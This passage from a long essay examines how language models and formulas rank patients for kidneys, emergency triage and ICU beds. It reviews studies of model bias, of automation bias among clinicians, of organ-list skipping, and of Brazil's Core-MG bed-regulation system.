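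In each story two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, and has either stopped or carried on since the diagnosis. The models rated how responsible B was for the habit, for the disease and for going without a transplant, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also chose whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to one of them at random. Each model did this in ten separate sessions for every version of the story, and the researchers compared the results with those of an earlier study of people.

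People and models gave almost the same average rating for B's responsibility for the habit, at 4.42 and 4.43. But most people gave the kidney to A, while the models usually chose at random and rated it unfair to base the decision on B's behaviour. Extended reasoning widened this gap by raising the responsibility ratings for most model families and, if anything, moving the allocations further towards chance. The models also lowered their ratings much more than people did when B had no way of knowing the risks. Similar patterns appeared in stories about lung cancer and hip replacement, though the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

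Models chose at random in the blame study but almost never flipped a coin in the kidney survey. This may be because models in the blame study are told that A gets the kidney because of B's behaviour, which makes the moral issue hard to miss. In the kidney survey, drinking appears as a number next to the patient's age, and it could equally be a sign of how long the new kidney will last. The earlier questions about responsibility probably don't explain the difference, because the results stayed much the same when the researchers asked each question by itself. The two studies also used different sets of models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. Still, the blame study shows that language models do not always avoid choosing at random.

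The gap between people and models is not necessarily a defect in the models. Childress, who wanted doctors to choose at random among patients who could benefit, would have preferred the models' choices. Training these models to match the human majority, as the kidney researchers did with their smaller ones, would teach them to count a patient's illness against the patient. Harris made this objection to the Moral Machine, and it applies whenever researchers treat disagreement with the public as an error to fix.

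### One detail in an emergency record

An invented kidney case has no correct answer to check a model's choice against. Emergency departments offer a better test because their records show what happened to the patient later.

Early results were encouraging. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models may be effective in assessing clinical acuity* (2024) reports that GPT-4 picked the more urgent of two adult patients in 89% of pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a doctor scored 86%. But an average can hide a consistent bias, and *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* found one in a model that compared children. The model was right nearly 90% of the time when the infant was the more urgent case, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when the adolescent was. The researchers had asked only which child was sicker, so a principle of treating the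 youngest first would not justify this bias.

Philip Jarrett, an emergency doctor at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, and his colleagues looked for details that cause such errors. Their paper, *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The team took records from hospitals at Stanford and in Boston and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival. In each pair, only one patient later deteriorated. Three open-source models chose which patient should go first. Given only neutral clinical facts, all three picked the right patient at rates well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and counted how often the model switched to the other patient.

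Researchers made 221,556 comparisons between patients, using 18 kinds of detail. Darlene Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and both hospitals' records. This description turned the choice against the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.

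The choice of words also made a difference. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) lists some of the paired phrases, such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and "17 visits in the past 12 months". The more stigmatising phrase always did more damage, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But part of the effect may come from the facts rather than the tone, because the paired phrases don't carry quite the same information. For example, "Active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" mentions heroin use that day, while "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" doesn't mention any recent use.

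The models compared two patients at a time, but a waiting room holds more. If a patient waits with nine others who look equally ill, and the label makes her lose 9.5% of the comparisons, the worst case in the study, she drops a little under one place on average. For many patients that would mean a short delay, but for someone about to deteriorate it could be serious. The same label will also be in the patient's record at every visit.

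### Race and gender

Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm in Jarrett's study, but another experiment seems to contradict this. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes work by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang, who built 20 small teams by combining five open-weight models with four ways of passing messages between them. They gave the teams 120 real cases from the Boston hospital, in versions identical except for a word such as "Black" or "White". The teams rated the "Black" version as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

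Both results could be true because the two teams measured different things. Jarrett's team counted only cases in which the sicker patient lost priority. Their measure records no harm if a word makes a patient seem more urgent, even though someone else in a full waiting room would then wait longer.

It is also unclear whether the shift is a mistake. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff were 41% more likely to underrate the urgency of Black men's cases than white women's. A model that moved Black patients up might be correcting for this or adding a new error. Comparing two versions of one record can't show which it is doing, but researchers could find out by checking the model's choices against patients' later outcomes.

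Gender has a less predictable effect. According to OpenTrain's summary of the EQUITRIAGE study, swapping the patient's gender changed the urgency score in 9.9 to 43.8% of cases, depending on which of five models was used. One of the five was Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than any model in the kidney survey. A DeepSeek model tended to rate one gender as more urgent even though its scores were well calibrated against hospital admissions. As with the software that predicted costs, a calibration check alone would not have revealed the problem.

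### Exchange rates between nationalities

The most widely quoted finding of this kind concerns nationality. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving some number of people in one country from a terminal illness and a different number in another. They repeated each question and reversed the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

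They then turned the choices into utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a model's answers favour each outcome. Their statistical model gives outcome *x* an average utility μ*x* and a variance σ²*x*. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large gap into nearly 100%. For each country they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of people at which their curves reach the same height. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life. The model's answers also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese.

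A slight preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate if *a* is small, meaning that the model's answers hardly respond to how many people are saved. When two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the gap between their *b* values divided by *a*. If a model picks Japanese patients over an equal number of Americans 58% of the time, and the square root in the formula equals 1, the gap is 0.2. The exchange rate is then 1.2 to one if *a* is 1, but 7.4 to one if *a* is 0.1. Whether this explains GPT-4o's ratio of ten to one depends on how small its *a* was.

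In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell noted that Mazeika's questions offered no way to treat the two groups as equal. When they added a neutral option, the models usually chose it, and most of the apparent ranking disappeared. There is also some doubt about what the questions measure, because a model could favour someone with a terminal illness in a poor country on the assumption that she is less likely to get other help.

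The method still has merit. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, partly because what people say about themselves is unreliable. If a model is neutral when it can be but leans the same way whenever it must choose, that tendency is real and could matter in a system that has to choose. A blogger writing as Arctotherium repeated the exercise on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025). Most again gave unequal rates, this time between races and other groups, and Grok 4 Fast came closest to treating them equally. The results show that the pattern isn't unique to GPT-4o, but they don't answer Khan's objection because the test still forced a choice.

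Offering a neutral option changed the models' answers a lot on questions about nationality and hardly at all on the kidney pairs. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that developers train models to treat nationalities equally but give them no comparable training about drinkers or 70-year-olds.

### From a survey answer to a hospital

Forced choices are a good way to test whether a particular fact affects a model's decision. If two patient records differ by one word and the answers shift the same way over many trials, the word caused the shift, at least for that model and that way of asking. This is stronger evidence than most studies of human triage can produce, because researchers can't send the same patient to the same nurse twice and change only the label.

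The size of a preference is harder to measure. A model that picks the younger patient 60 times out of 60 might still do so if the older one stood to gain 20 more years, or it might switch if the older one stood to gain just one more. To find out, researchers have to increase the benefit on one side until the answer changes, as Mazeika's team did with the number of lives.

A choice also combines an estimate with a value judgment. A model that puts a frequent visitor lower in the queue may be underestimating how ill she is, or it may be giving her illness less weight than someone else's. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates the two by asking a model for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another. If the model sends patients to hospital whenever its own estimate passes 10%, it is acting as though a missed emergency were nine times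 as bad as a needless trip, because at that point one chance in ten of the greater harm balances nine chances in ten of the lesser. In general, a threshold *t* implies a ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*. Better data may help if a label such as "frequent visitor" lowers the estimate, but medical data cannot justify raising the threshold because of the label, which would hold that patient to a different standard.

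Hospitals would also rarely ask the question as bluntly as a survey does. They would give the model a rule, full notes and perhaps a list of forbidden factors, and they would need to know whether it followed the rule and ignored those factors. In some runs of the same study, the researchers told the model in ordinary language how much more serious one error was than the other. Surveys that supply no rule show only what a model does by default. That default still matters because written rules never cover every case, and the model will fall back on it when they don't.

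Forcing a model to choose between two patients can't reveal some failures, because one of them always gets the kidney. A product that advises patients one at a time can send all of them home. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, which the public can consult directly. Doctors in New York tried 60 scenarios in 960 conversations, varying the patient's race, gender and access to care. The product handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well, but it underrated the urgency of more than half the cases that needed emergency care. Patients in such cases lose their chance of prompt treatment without being compared with anyone else.

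Finally, each result comes from specific model versions. The kidney survey used models from 2024 and 2025, most of which their makers have since replaced, and later ones may answer differently. More capable models won't necessarily choose more like humans, since extended reasoning made models' answers less like human ones in the blame study. Repeating the kidney survey takes only 840 answers per model, so a hospital could do it every time the supplier changes the software. A version built from the hospital's own past cases would be even better.

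## How people choose, and the case for automation

A hospital that finds faults in a model still has to ask whether its own staff choose any better. People who want to automate more of the decision argue that they don't, because doctors and nurses predict less well than a formula, disagree about the same patient and favour some groups over others. They add that people are slow to sort a crowd of casualties, and that having to choose harms them. Some of the evidence is about 70 years old.

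### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about roughly 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. They predicted, for example, which students would fail or which prisoners would break parole. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%. More experienced experts had no advantage.

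Part of the explanation is that people's judgements are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of psychologists who were diagnosing patients from a personality test. The formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, because they applied each psychologist's own weighting of the test scores the same way every time.

*AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a recent comparison at seven hospitals. More than 500 nurses and a model predicted which of nearly 50,000 emergency visits would end in admission, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not make the model's significantly more accurate. But doctors decide who is admitted, so the model may partly have learned their habits.

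Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. The broken leg is a good reason to disregard the prediction. A nurse who notices something that isn't in the record is in the same position. But Meehl worried that experts think they have found such exceptions far more often than they actually have.

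All of this evidence concerns forecasts of an outcome that somebody had already chosen. As in the ventilator case, a better forecast doesn't settle which rule to use, so the evidence supports delegating the estimate but not the choice.

### Disagreement and bias

In 2018 Binoy Mistry and colleagues gave written cases with official answers to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, all trained in the Emergency Severity Index. The nurses chose the official urgency level 59% of the time overall, but only 44% for the most urgent cases. Experience made no difference here either. Nurses might do better with a patient in front of them, but it seems clear that a patient's place in the queue depends partly on who is on duty, whereas a formula gives the same score whoever enters the patient's results.

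Staff are also biased, as the study of five million emergency visits found when it compared Black men with white women. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that a language model that would obtain patients' consent to surgery should not be held to a standard of neutrality that doctors don't meet. They would judge such a tool by its likely harms and benefits, not by whether anyone can follow its reasoning.

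That is hard to reconcile with another argument for automation, that patients can inspect a published rule. This is a real advantage over a committee whose members keep their reasons to themselves, but a hospital loses it by using a language model instead of a formula such as the American lung score.

A formula that makes the same error every time can wrongly exclude more patients than inconsistent doctors do, even if it is more accurate on average. Suppose that a certain kind of patient has a 30% risk of dying, and that a hospital excludes anyone whose estimated risk is above 35%. If the doctors' estimates scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they wrongly exclude about 31% of these patients. A formula that puts the risk at 36% every time excludes all of them, although it is much more accurate by the usual measure, with an average squared error of 36 compared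 with 100 for the doctors.

Defenders of automation can fairly answer that one repeated error is easier to find and fix than thousands of scattered ones. But that only helps if someone looks for the error. Under the British liver score, for example, cancer patients rarely received livers for three years.

### When people skip the list

American organ allocation shows what people do when they can depart from a computed ranking. For each donated organ, a computer ranks the eligible patients. One of 55 non-profit organ procurement organisations must then offer the organ to each patient's doctors in that order. The doctors often refuse, because the computer finds only possible matches. Placing an organ outside the official order is called allocation out of sequence, and HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* notes that this generally breaks the transplant network's policy.

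Officials once tolerated skipping patients on the waiting list as a last resort, to save an organ from going to waste. According to a study summarised in Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Health Equity*, 342 kidneys from deceased donors were allocated out of sequence in 2020, or 2% of those transplanted. In 2023, the number was 2,927, or 16%. The true figures may be higher, since *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* found that some organisations' coding hid part of the practice. For all organs together, staff skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants in 2024, according to a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025).

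One of the people they skipped was Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan whose antibodies ruled out almost every donor. In spring 2024 he was effectively first in line for an excellent kidney from Texas. The kidney had gone to a hospital in Illinois for a patient who needed several organs, and when that operation did not go ahead, the rules required the Texas organisation to offer it to Marcus. Instead it let the Illinois hospital give the kidney to any patient it chose. The hospital chose a man in his forties who had waited less than six months and was 3,557 places lower on the list. Marcus later received a poorer match and still needed dialysis two days a week.

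In what staff call an open offer, they pick a hospital and let it choose the patient. At least 16 hospitals keep "hot lists" of patients to call. Some of their reasons for choosing a patient are defensible, such as the patient's agreement to accept a lower-quality organ, but hospitals also have an interest in choosing healthier people, because regulators and insurers watch how many patients survive the first year after a transplant. In recent years, about 80% of donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, but the share was below 40% when staff skipped the waiting list.

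Leaders of the procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. Hospitals refuse so many offers that an organ can deteriorate before one accepts it, and the government grades the organisations on how many they place. The American Society of Nephrology says that transplant centres protect their success rates by turning down marginal kidneys that procurement organisations are under pressure to place. Jesse Schold, a researcher quoted by CU Anschutz, says that staff are "just trying to find a home" for a kidney.

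This explanation must be true of some organs, but it doesn't fit the overall record well. Of the kidneys that went out of sequence in 2024, 37% were of above-average quality. The share of organs that nobody used rose while the practice spread, although it might have risen further without the practice. One organisation in St. Louis began making open offers for any kidney that had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the threshold to eight hours and then six, though a kidney can last 48 hours on a pump. Open offers also save money on staff.

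The harm is hard to measure from the number of skipped patients. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after getting near the top of a list and being passed over, but their doctors might have refused the organ anyway, and each organ they missed went to somebody else. Yu, a researcher, told HCPLive (2026) that transplant centres may never learn that staff bypassed them. Yu's team found no significant difference in how the patients or their kidneys fared. This suggests that the organs weren't wasted, but it doesn't show that they went where they would do the most good, since healthier recipients usually had less to gain.

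The list does not remove inequality by itself either. In 2024, White people made up 39% of those registered and received 46% of transplants. They received 50% of the transplants for which staff skipped the list, so staff discretion widened the gap from seven percentage points to eleven. The kidney study found a somewhat different pattern, in which the patients who benefited from skipping were more often older, Hispanic, privately insured and not yet on dialysis.

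For years almost nobody enforced the order, and the network's own committee closed more than 99.5% of cases without action. On 21 February 2025, after officials saw a summary of the newspaper's findings, the health secretary ordered a change, and OPTN (2025) responded with plans to tighten its definitions and make members comply. That August the government launched a public dashboard of skipped patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. In December HRSA (2025) also reported that some hospitals had accepted an organ for one patient and then given it to a "backup", and that the procurement organisation had changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no" in the records. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the health department still had no detailed plans for the next phase of reform.

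This is the best evidence in the case for automation, because it shows how people use discretion under pressure. Staff were rarely responding to an unusual fact about the case that the ranking had missed. When they made an open offer, they had often not compared the patients at all. Still, the fault lay with incentives as much as with human judgement, and the organisations that set a six-hour limit could have programmed a computer to apply it. The staff were also reacting to a weakness in the official ranking, which gives them no quick way to place an organ that a hundred doctors will refuse. Software that predicted refusals might provide one, under a rule that everyone could read.

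### Trials of machines against clinicians

Good forecasts don't guarantee that patients do better, so trials matter more than accuracy figures, but there are very few trials. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 review, found six studies, none of them a randomised trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found one trial among five studies of ambulance dispatch.

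*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a decision close to the one at issue. The trial covered cases in two Swedish regions where nurses had judged that two or more callers needed an ambulance, but not urgently, and only one ambulance was free. In a random half of these cases, the dispatcher saw which caller a model rated as the highest risk, but could ignore the rating. The researchers then checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the sickest caller, as measured by the vital signs that crews recorded on arrival.

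The ambulance was sent to the right patient in 68.3% of cases with the model and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have been right in 55.7%, partly because ties counted as correct. The model therefore changed about one decision in 17 for the better, and even with its help the choices were much closer to chance than to perfection. The result is also fragile. The trial stopped early, at 1,245 cases, to meet the needs of a doctoral thesis, and the researchers warn that the difference can lose statistical significance if the random step that filled in missing vital signs is repeated. Nobody knows whether the change saved any lives.

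Dispatchers followed the model in 81% of cases. If they had always followed it, 72.2% of the ambulances would have gone to the sickest caller. This implies that when dispatchers went against the model, its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs, which is consistent with Meehl's findings. But vital signs don't measure everything a nurse might reasonably care about, such as pain.

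The model's score combined four predictions: abnormal findings when the crew arrived, a journey with lights and sirens, treatment on the way, and admission or death. Even for this modest tool, the developers had to decide what "sickest" meant. They weighted the predictions 4:2:1:1 so that the score would behave like the standard one based on vital signs.

The evidence for larger claims is weaker. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments. When comparing a patient who became critically ill with one who did not, the models rated the first as higher risk about 87% of the time. The reviewers projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but also 45 to 120 more false alarms. There would be roughly three or four more false alarms for each additional patient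 caught, and in a crowded department every false alarm makes someone else wait. The reviewers stress that none of this shows that patients fare better.

One study, Boğa's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026), does claim fewer deaths. It reports that among 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital, the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with an AI system than with the Manchester Triage System, a standard set of flowcharts. Relying on this result would be unwise. The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational, and the ethics committee approved it seven months after the data were collected. The criteria for high risk were supposed to be the same for every group, but 20% of the Manchester patients met them and only 10% of the AI patients did. If the Manchester patients were sicker to begin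 with, that alone could explain many of the deaths.

### In the Moment

The most ambitious attempt to delegate triage is In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. At its launch, DARPA (2022) argued that triage often has no single right answer, and that two experienced commanders may choose differently. The agency therefore set out to measure the traits that shape an expert's decisions and build software with the same traits, rather than look for the correct choice. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a score for how closely the software matches a person, which would indicate how far to trust the software. DARPA's stated goal is software that people trust to decide independently.

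The programme's evaluators have published some results as slides. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four traits: ranking patients by their moral responsibility for what happened ("merit focus"), favouring members of one's own unit ("affiliation focus"), concern for one's own safety, and readiness to leave a patient to search for more casualties. Language models adjusted to a person's traits matched that person's decisions significantly better than unadjusted models did.

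The evaluators then showed decisions by different systems to 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. People trusted a system more if it decided as they did, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match explained roughly 5% of the differences in trust. When they had to delegate to either the matched system or the unadjusted one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. They could not keep the decision for themselves, so the result doesn't show whether they wanted a machine to decide at all. Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations* describes an earlier plan that would be a better test, because it included a human professional among the candidates and hid which was which.

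These results include no patient outcomes, and the programme's second phase has moved to cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, a contractor on the programme.

The approach also undermines one of the main arguments for automation. If software copies whichever medic it is paired with, the order of treatment will depend on that medic's preferences, much as it now depends on which nurse is on duty. Some of those preferences should have no influence. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, which rules out considering blame or which unit a patient belongs to. Measuring these preferences is useful for learning how medics behave, but building them into the software would make a known fault permanent.

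### Speed, and the burden of choosing

Speed is a strong reason to automate only when ranking patients is what delays treatment. A computer can rank 200 casualties in less time than a medic needs to take one pulse, but it needs all their pulse readings first. After an explosion, the time saved therefore depends on having sensors or enough people to collect the readings. In the Swedish trial, the time between comparing the callers and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96 when dispatchers saw the model's choice. By then, the callers who went first had typically waited about half an hour, with or without the model. For kidneys, the ranking is already instant, and the hours are spent on phone calls.

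A more personal argument for automation is that it could spare the staff. In the spring of 2020, after reports of Italian doctors weeping in hospital corridors, Robert Truog and colleagues warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that withdrawing ventilators from patients who wanted to live could scar the clinicians involved. They proposed a committee of respected colleagues who were not treating the patients, which would leave the bedside doctor free to fight for her own patient. A computed ranking might do the same. But a committee can provide this relief without a machine, and with a machine the doctor would still have to tell the family, which is much of what hurts.

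### If the premises hold

Suppose a hospital has openly agreed to give ventilators to the patients whose survival they would improve most. Its model estimates that improvement better than its doctors do, someone regularly checks the model's errors for each group of patients, and patients are arriving faster than a committee can review them. If doctors depart from the model's ranking without any information it lacks, fewer patients will survive on average. The hospital would have good reason to follow the ranking by default and to require staff to explain every exception.

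A printed formula could satisfy every premise, so the conclusion doesn't depend on modern AI. But it requires the initial agreement, which is missing when a hospital simply asks a language model to choose.

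## Whether a human with the final say still decides

Following a computed ranking by default is defensible only if staff can depart from it when they have good reason. Operators of these systems usually promise that a doctor has the final say. A doctor's signature doesn't show this, because she may have had no means to override the ranking.

### What a real override needs

The doctor needs enough time to read the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes doctors at an American insurer who signed off batches of denials that software had prepared. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software handled routine, low-cost tests that patients had already had. That makes the errors less serious, but the doctors still had too little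 time to review the claims.

She also needs information that the system didn't use. If she sees only the score and the entries behind it, she can catch a typing error, but she can't learn of a fact the system left out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Her disagreement has to change the result. Sarah Meredith's doctors knew her well, but they had no power to overrule the British liver score.

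Finally, she must be able to disagree without being worse off for it. An employer can punish disagreement openly, by counting departures from the system against her, or without meaning to. If staff must justify every exception in writing but never have to justify following the ranking, agreeing is always less work. A hospital that wants written reasons for exceptions, as it probably should, could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

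Even with all four, review can make decisions worse. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The reviewers correct 30 of those errors, but they also reverse 45 of the 900 correct results. The hospital now has 115 wrong decisions instead of 100, yet it can truthfully report that its doctors overrode the system 75 times, which sounds like healthy oversight. With 45 mistaken reversals, the reviewers would have to correct 45 of the 100 errors to keep the total from rising.

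So the number of overrides alone is weak evidence of whether a human still decides. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of the safety warnings they saw when prescribing drugs. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, and people who see enough irrelevant warnings stop reading them.

### When doctors follow a wrong answer

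Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias*, a review of 74 studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled experiments and estimated that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The effect can be much larger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually made up by the researchers. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience clearly helped, but the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%. Because every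 mammogram came with a suggestion, the study can't show how the same radiologists would have done without one.

The usual remedy is to have the system show the basis for its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this by giving 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe and asking for the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points. Deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11 points. When clinicians also saw an image of what a biased model had relied on, which could be plainly irrelevant, their accuracy still fell by 9 points. The difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

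Training doesn't reliably stop people from following bad AI advice either. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who received sound advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on six written cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73%.

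All these doctors were diagnosing invented or past cases, so they could not harm a patient, and none of them was ranking one patient against another. An experiment on emergency calls comes closer to triage. In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (2022), Adam and colleagues asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, to read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without advice, participants treated Black and white men alike, and Muslim and non-Muslim men alike. When a biased model recommended the police more often for Black or Muslim men, the participants' choices became biased too. But their choices stayed unbiased when an equally biased model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response.

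This is a good reason to prefer a system that informs to one that recommends by default, even if both run the same model. It also matters when people see the AI's opinion. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to write down their own opinion before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often afterwards, even when it was right, so this makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

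A hospital can measure whether its reviewers catch errors. Airport security software has long inserted images of fake weapons into real X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly add invented patients to the review queue, some with wrong scores and some with correct ones, and count how many scores of each kind the doctors change.

### Core-MG and the court order

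In 2026, Minas Gerais, a Brazilian state of 21 million people, severely tested the promise that a human would have the final say. Patients in small-town hospitals there who need intensive care usually have to move to a larger hospital. Staff called regulators, some of them doctors, match transfer requests to free beds across the public system. From 2006 they worked in 13 regional centres, using a platform called SUSfácil. In October 2025 the state announced a replacement, Regulação 4.0, now generally known as Core-MG, which uses AI and has a central office in Belo Horizonte, the state capital, manage requests. A university laboratory in another state developed the new system.

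In March 2026 the state health secretary, Fábio Baccheretti, told journalists that AI "does not replace the doctor", according to *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*, a bulletin from the state news service, Agência Minas. He said the software would organise information and help doctors find serious cases sooner, and that the state planned to employ more regulating doctors.

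State prosecutors went to court over the change. According to Estado de Minas, they argued that the government should have phased the system in, that it had bypassed the usual competition for software contracts, and that the patient data already in SUSfácil could not be transferred automatically. Judge Wenderson de Souza Lima suspended the new system and ordered the state to reactivate the old one immediately. He accepted that such an abrupt switch violated principles of public administration, including efficiency and continuity of service. His ruling concerned how the state had introduced the system, and he did not find that the AI had ranked anyone wrongly.

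Core-MG ran anyway. Agência Minas' *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, a bulletin of 2 June, dates the start to 19 May, and a second bulletin on 19 June marks the system's first month. Neither bulletin mentions the court's order or explains whether a higher court lifted the suspension, the state reached an arrangement with the prosecutors, or officials carried on despite it.

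### The death of Rebeca Molina

Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, which relies on the Brazilian outlet MG1, gives the family's account of the death of Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, who was 32. She entered hospital in São João Nepomuceno, a small municipality, on 2 June with what doctors took for gallstones. She deteriorated quickly and needed an intensive-care bed elsewhere. She waited five days for one, and during that time her family went to court to try to speed up the transfer. The bed was 300 kilometres away, and she died within hours of reaching it.

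Her twin sister, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, a lawyer, says that Core-MG underrated how ill Molina was and did not respond properly as her test results got worse. She told MG1 that Molina should have scored 10 but the system would accept only 6.8. She also said that doctors had lost the freedom to decide that a patient was gravely ill.

The state health department replied that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing care or finding beds. It said staff had registered Molina immediately, and that the choice of bed depends on which suitable beds are free as well as distance. The recorded cause of death was septic shock, but doctors were still investigating whether something else, possibly botulism, had contributed.

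No one in these accounts disputes the wait, the distance or the death. Molina's family claims that the system held her at 6.8, that she should have been a 10, and that a 10 would have saved her. No court or investigator had confirmed these claims when Gizmodo reported the case. The last claim is the hardest to establish. If no suitable bed was free anywhere in those five days, a higher score would not have helped her. If beds became free and went to patients with scores of 7 or 8, the 6.8 may have contributed to Molina's death, unless those patients were just as ill. The system's records could show which happened.

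The records could also show what the regulating doctors did. In a 19 June bulletin, Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma*, the state said that software first classifies requests using the information hospitals enter, and that regulating doctors then reassess every request by clinical criteria, severity and available beds. This seems to contradict the sister's claim that doctors lost their autonomy, but both could be true, because they may refer to different doctors. The doctor at Molina's bedside could see her getting worse but could not assign her a bed, while the regulating doctor who could assign one knew only what was on the screen. An override requires both knowledge of the patient's condition and the authority to assign a bed, and these may have been split between the two doctors.

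AI didn't create that division, since SUSfácil also relied on regulators who never met the patient. But AI may have made it worse if the form has no good way to record what the bedside doctor sees, or if a regulator now looks at a number first. The experiments on automation bias make the second possibility plausible, but they are not evidence about what happened to Molina.

### The state's figures and the July hearing

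The 19 June bulletin also reports that requests rose from about 2,500 a day to about 4,500 and that the average wait fell. If a regulating doctor spent ten minutes on each of 4,500 requests, reassessing them all would take 750 hours a day, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. At one minute each, it would take about nine shifts. The bulletin doesn't give the number of doctors doing this work, how long they spend on a request or how often they change the first classification. Those figures would support the promise of human review better than anything Agência Minas published.

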